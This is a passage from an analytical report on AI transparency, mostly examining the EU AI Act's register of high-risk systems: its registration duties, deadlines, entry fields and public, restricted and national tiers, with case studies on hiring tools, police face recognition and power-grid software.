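Outsiders use Anthropic's published results to check its reasoning. MCNAIR, a group that reviewed the chemical and biological findings in the September card, pointed out that Anthropic had introduced its newest automated test for novel weapons in May. The Next Web noticed that the company had changed its threshold for such weapons from AI that can "significantly help" people to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. The new threshold is harder to meet, and outsiders could criticise the change only because both versions were public.

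In a June policy paper, Anthropic (2026) proposes that the law require developers of advanced models to test for catastrophic risks, bring in outside evaluators and disclose results and incidents on an ongoing basis. Anthropic already does much of this and would gain if its competitors had to do the same, but that doesn't make the proposal wrong.

The US government has been less open about its own tests. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The government has refused to release information about the framework.

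Keeping the test questions secret is easy to defend, because they could guide a weapon maker and a developer who had them could train a model to pass. But an attacker gains almost nothing from knowing which models the government tests, how long testing takes or what happens after a bad result. Buyers need that information to judge what a government test is worth, and Congress needs it to judge whether officials treat companies equally. The government could publish the procedure and keep the questions secret.

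## The European Union's register of high-risk AI systems

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires the European Commission to run a database of high-risk AI systems that anyone can search. Police and border systems go into a section that only officials may read, and systems that help run power or water supplies go into national registers instead. The Commission hasn't finished the database, so there are no attacks to study yet, but the rules are detailed enough to show what most entries would reveal.

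### Who must register

The act distinguishes providers, which develop AI systems or sell them under their own name, from deployers, which use them. Its Annex III lists eight sensitive areas, including biometrics, education, employment and law enforcement. According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 49*, a provider must register itself and its system before putting a high-risk system from one of these areas on the market. Public authorities must also register before they use one. Registration is optional for private companies that use one. Systems for critical infrastructure follow a separate rule.

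Some systems in these areas are exempt from the act's strict duties because their provider concludes that they pose no significant risk, for example because they perform only a narrow procedural task. The provider must still register them. The Commission's proposal for the Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law that simplified the AI Act, would have abolished this duty. Industry largely welcomed the idea, but civil society and some legislators feared a loophole, according to IAPP's *A view from Brussels*, a column from an association of privacy professionals. Legislators kept the duty but required less information, according to Travers Smith's *EU agrees to delay key AI Act compliance deadlines*.

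The final text, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), deleted two fields from these entries. Providers no longer have to summarise why they consider a system exempt or list the countries where they offer it, and only name the legal condition they rely on. A reader can therefore see that a company calls its tool a narrow procedural aid but not why the company thinks so, which is the part most worth checking. The lawmakers justified the cut by the cost of compliance and didn't mention security. National authorities can still ask for the provider's full assessment.

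### When the duty starts

The Omnibus left it unclear when companies had to start registering their systems. It postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the act's chapter on high-risk systems, until 2 December 2027 for the areas in Annex III. But Article 49, which requires registration, is in Section 5, which kept the act's general starting date of 2 August 2026. Henning (2026) points out in *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards* that this could mean companies still had to register by August 2026.

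The later date seems the better reading, because the rules in Section 1 that define a high-risk system don't apply yet. The European Commission also says in its general answers on the act that the duties for Annex III systems begin on 2 December 2027. Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including business registration documentation requirement and legacy system grace period*, an entry in a tracker of technology rules, gives the same date for registering exempt systems.

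Companies could hardly have registered in August anyway. The database's website then carried the label "POC", presumably for "proof of concept", and Henning reports that the Commission will not establish the register until the second half of 2027. The delay may cause problems for police forces that want to use live face recognition in public places before then, because the act requires registration first. They may start first and register later only in urgent cases.

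Even after December 2027, the register will omit many systems for years. Providers needn't comply for systems already on the market unless they significantly change the design, and selling one copy before the deadline exempts later copies of the same model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption gives a company with a new hiring tool a reason to launch it before the deadline. Software changes often, though, so many of these products will probably lose the exemption when their makers redesign them.

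### What an entry contains

The table compares a public entry for a high-risk system with a restricted entry for a system used in law enforcement, migration, asylum or border control. The fields come from the European Commission's *Annex VIII* and the exceptions from Article 49.

| Information | Public entry | Restricted entry |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's name and contact details | Yes | Yes |
| Trade name or other identifying reference | Yes | Yes |
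| Intended purpose, and the functions the system supports | Yes | Yes |
| Data the system uses and how it works, in brief | Yes | No |
| Whether the system is on the market, withdrawn or recalled | Yes | Yes |
| Certificate from an outside assessor, where the act requires one | Yes | No |
| EU countries where the system is available | Yes | Yes |
| Provider's declaration that the system meets the act's rules | Yes | No |
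| Instructions for use | Yes | No |
| Link to further information | Optional | No |
| Public authority that uses the system | Yes | Yes |
| Summaries of that authority's assessments of the effects on fundamental rights and data protection | Yes | No |

A restricted entry keeps seven of the provider's thirteen points and three of the five that a public authority supplies. For an exempt police system, the restricted entry also omits the legal condition behind the exemption. Because the Omnibus deleted the list of countries for exempt systems, it isn't clear how the database will match such an entry to the right country's supervisor.

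The European Commission's *Article 71* requires the public entries to be easy to navigate and machine-readable, so both researchers and attackers can download and sort them. The entries also include the names and contact details of the people responsible for registering each system. Providers that test a system in real conditions before release register the test separately, and only the Commission and supervisory authorities can read that record unless the provider agrees to publish it.

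### Why there are three levels

The act's preamble, in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 131 Registration obligations for providers and deployers of high-risk AI systems*, justifies the public section as a way to make the work of the Commission and the member states easier and to increase transparency towards the public. It also describes the restricted section and the national registers but gives no reason for either. The European Commission's *Welcome to the High-Risk AI Systems Database* comes closest to giving one when it refers to "security-relevant systems" that only supervisory authorities can see.

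There is a good reason to treat infrastructure separately, though it isn't in the preamble. Under the act, a hiring tool is high-risk because it might treat applicants unfairly, which doesn't interest a saboteur. But a system in the power supply is high-risk because its failure would endanger people, which is what a saboteur looks for. A public list of such systems would make them easier for a saboteur to find, which is the attention hazard that Bostrom describes.

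Errors in police systems can harm innocent people, as errors in hiring tools can, but some people also have a strong motive to evade police systems.

### A hiring tool

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applications. The software's entry in the register is public, so an applicant can read what it is for, which data it uses and roughly how it works, but not whether a private employer uses it. If a city council uses the software, the council must register too, and its entry includes a summary of how the software might affect people's rights.

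A supervisory authority sees the same entry and can demand the supporting documents. A researcher can compare it with entries for competing products and perhaps notice that one product uses data that could disadvantage women or older people.

The most likely attacker is an applicant who wants to fool the ranking. The instructions for use would probably help this applicant most, because the act requires them to describe known circumstances that could affect the system's accuracy. Someone who wants to steal applicants' data would get the name of a responsible employee to use in a forged email. Neither would learn much new, since the company advertises the product and gives the instructions to every customer.

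Registration therefore hardly changes the chance that an attacker finds the tool. It may slightly raise the chance that an attempt to fool the tool succeeds, but the company can change the ranking, and one undeserved interview does little damage. Outside scrutiny can also reduce the harm from unfair rejections, which the expected-loss calculation leaves out, so publishing the entry is worthwhile.

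### A police face-recognition system

If a police force uses software that compares faces in camera footage with a list of wanted people, the public cannot learn anything from the register, even that the software has an entry. Only the Commission and certain national supervisors may read the entry. In areas such as policing, member states must appoint a data protection authority, or a body that meets similar conditions, as supervisor. According to the preamble, each supervisor sees only its own country's section, so only the Commission can compare police systems across Europe.

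The supervisor can see in the restricted section who made the software, what it is for, where it is available and which force uses it. The supervisor has to ask how the software works and what the force concluded about its effects on people's rights. The need to keep these details from the public doesn't explain why they are left out, because the supervisor already has access to the restricted section. Entries may be kept short to make them less useful to anyone who steals them, as in other confidential registers, but a summary of the effects on people's rights needn't contain anything that would help a thief.

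An attacker learns nothing unless he breaks into the database. If the Commission published even the short entry, a wanted person would learn that the force uses face recognition and which product it bought. Many would already suspect the use of face recognition from visible cameras, news reports or court cases, and public tenders sometimes reveal the product. Knowing the product would also help little, because a mask hides a face from every product about equally well. The entry has no field for camera positions or the names on the watchlist, which would help a fugitive most.

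A more skilled attacker who knows the product could try to obtain a copy and test disguises against it until one works. A foreign intelligence service could break into the company that makes it and perhaps reach the watchlists of several police forces at once. Publishing the short entry would therefore probably raise the expected loss, but not by much for a widely used technology that people can see in operation.

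### Should police and border systems be public?

Statewatch, a group that monitors policing and civil liberties in Europe, objects to how little the act discloses about these systems. Statewatch's *Annex II*, part of a report on AI in policing and migration, reprints the act's list of fields and marks what police, migration, asylum and border systems may leave out. Critics argue that the restricted section hides the systems most able to harm people. An error in a hiring tool may deny an applicant an interview, while an error in a police or border system can lead to an arrest or a deportation. People also cannot switch to another police force the way an applicant can apply to another employer.

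Secrecy also makes such an error harder to challenge. People who suspect that a false match led to their arrest can't look up which system the police used, and their lawyers don't know which documents to request. The act, as amended by the Omnibus, lets bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as national equality authorities, obtain documents about an AI system from its supervisor. But it doesn't give them access to the restricted section, so they may not know that the system exists.

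Security officials can reply that offenders adapt to what they know. Smugglers who learned that border guards assess travellers by their route could change routes. A searchable list of every police system in Europe would also show which forces have no face recognition, and a gang could move to their areas. These concerns are reasonable, especially for tools that offenders would not expect.

But they are better reasons for hiding particular facts than for hiding whole areas. The smuggler needs to know how the system assesses travellers, which the short entry already omits. The gang needs to know which forces have the technology, and the Commission could leave that out while still publishing the product, its purpose and the countries where it is available. For live face recognition in public places, the act requires the Commission to publish yearly reports based on aggregate figures, so lawmakers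 evidently thought some information about police use was safe to release.

The security argument for secrecy is weakest for asylum. Claimants are the people most likely to exploit a system that helps officials assess asylum claims, and they might do so by adjusting their statements to it. Job applicants can do the same with a hiring tool, yet the act requires public information about how hiring tools work. The higher stakes of border policy could justify withholding the operating logic, but they don't obviously justify hiding that such a system exists or what the authority found when it assessed the risks to claimants' rights.

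Applying RAND's three questions to each field would separate public from non-public information better than the act does. The Commission could publish the provider, product, purpose and rights assessment by default, and let a police force withhold a field if it convinced its supervisor that disclosure would help offenders. This would give supervisors more work, and some might approve every request. But they would have to consider a reason for withholding each field, which the present rule doesn't require.

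### A system that controls a power grid

The last example is software that opens and closes switches in a city's electricity network to prevent overloads. Article 49 requires registration of such systems "at national level" but doesn't specify who must register them. The rule covers safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, in road traffic and in critical digital infrastructure, including some AI in data centres. The act's preamble gives the example of fire-alarm controls in cloud computing centres.

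The Omnibus narrowed the definition of a safety component to exclude systems used only for purposes unrelated to safety, such as efficiency or convenience, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. The switching software clearly qualifies as a safety component because its purpose is to prevent dangerous overloads, while software that only forecasts demand to save money probably doesn't. A program that balances the grid to cut costs is harder to classify, since its provider may describe it as an efficiency tool even though its failure could black out a city in winter. If the provider wrongly decides that it isn't a safety component, the program won't appear in any register.

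Public information about the switching software would vary by country. If a national register published the same fields as the EU database, along with the network operator's name, residents would learn that AI helps control their electricity. An attacker could use the same entry to find out which product protects which network, then study that product for flaws before approaching the operator.

This case resembles the hidden animal colony more than the data centre in the earlier arithmetic. Outsiders can see power lines but not the software that controls them, so a public entry could greatly raise the chance that an attacker finds the target. It could also make an attack more likely to succeed, and the damage could extend to a whole city. Publication might prompt the operator to improve security, but a ministry can require that privately because it has few operators to contact. Suppliers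 sometimes name large customers in advertisements, which weakens the case for secrecy. Otherwise, the link between product and operator is worth hiding.

Residents could still learn something useful from a published total, such as the number of networks that use AI to control switches, or from a list of approved products that doesn't name their users. The software's purpose is also much less sensitive than the name of the company that runs it in a particular city.

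Read literally, the act may give an exempt infrastructure system a public entry while a similar high-risk one goes in a national register. A provider that considers its infrastructure system exempt because it performs only a narrow task must still register it in the EU database under Article 49, and the database's restricted section covers only police, migration, asylum and border systems. Lawmakers probably didn't intend this difference, but the danger is probably small because the public entry wouldn't identify the operator or the country.

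### Are the national registers secure and consistent?

Article 49 doesn't specify what a national register must contain, who may read it or how a state must protect it. The lists of fields in Annex VIII apply only to the EU database. The preamble calls for an independent audit report on that database and for the Commission to consider its cybersecurity, but it includes neither provision for the national registers. For software flaws, by contrast, the EU has specified in detail which authorities receive a report and when an authority may delay passing it on.

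Member states therefore have to settle these questions themselves. In its answers to common questions on the database's website, the Commission names no national register and tells providers to contact their national authorities. If one state made its register public and another kept its register secret, the same product could have an open entry in one country and a hidden one in the other. An attacker could then learn what the product does from the open entry. Biologists face the same problem when one database rounds a location and another publishes it exactly.

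A thief who breaks into one national register gets only that country's entries. But separate registers also give thieves 27 places to try, and a small country may protect its register less well than the Commission could.

The greater weakness is that nobody is sure to see the entries from every country. If one company's software controlled switches in ten countries, a single flaw could affect all ten, much as a fire on one bridge cut several cables in Berlin. Each national register would cover only that country's systems, and Article 49 doesn't give the Commission access to the national registers. The states could agree on a few common fields, such as the provider, product and version, and let their infrastructure authorities compare them in confidence. The authorities could then find operators' shared dependence on a supplier without exchanging the operators' names.
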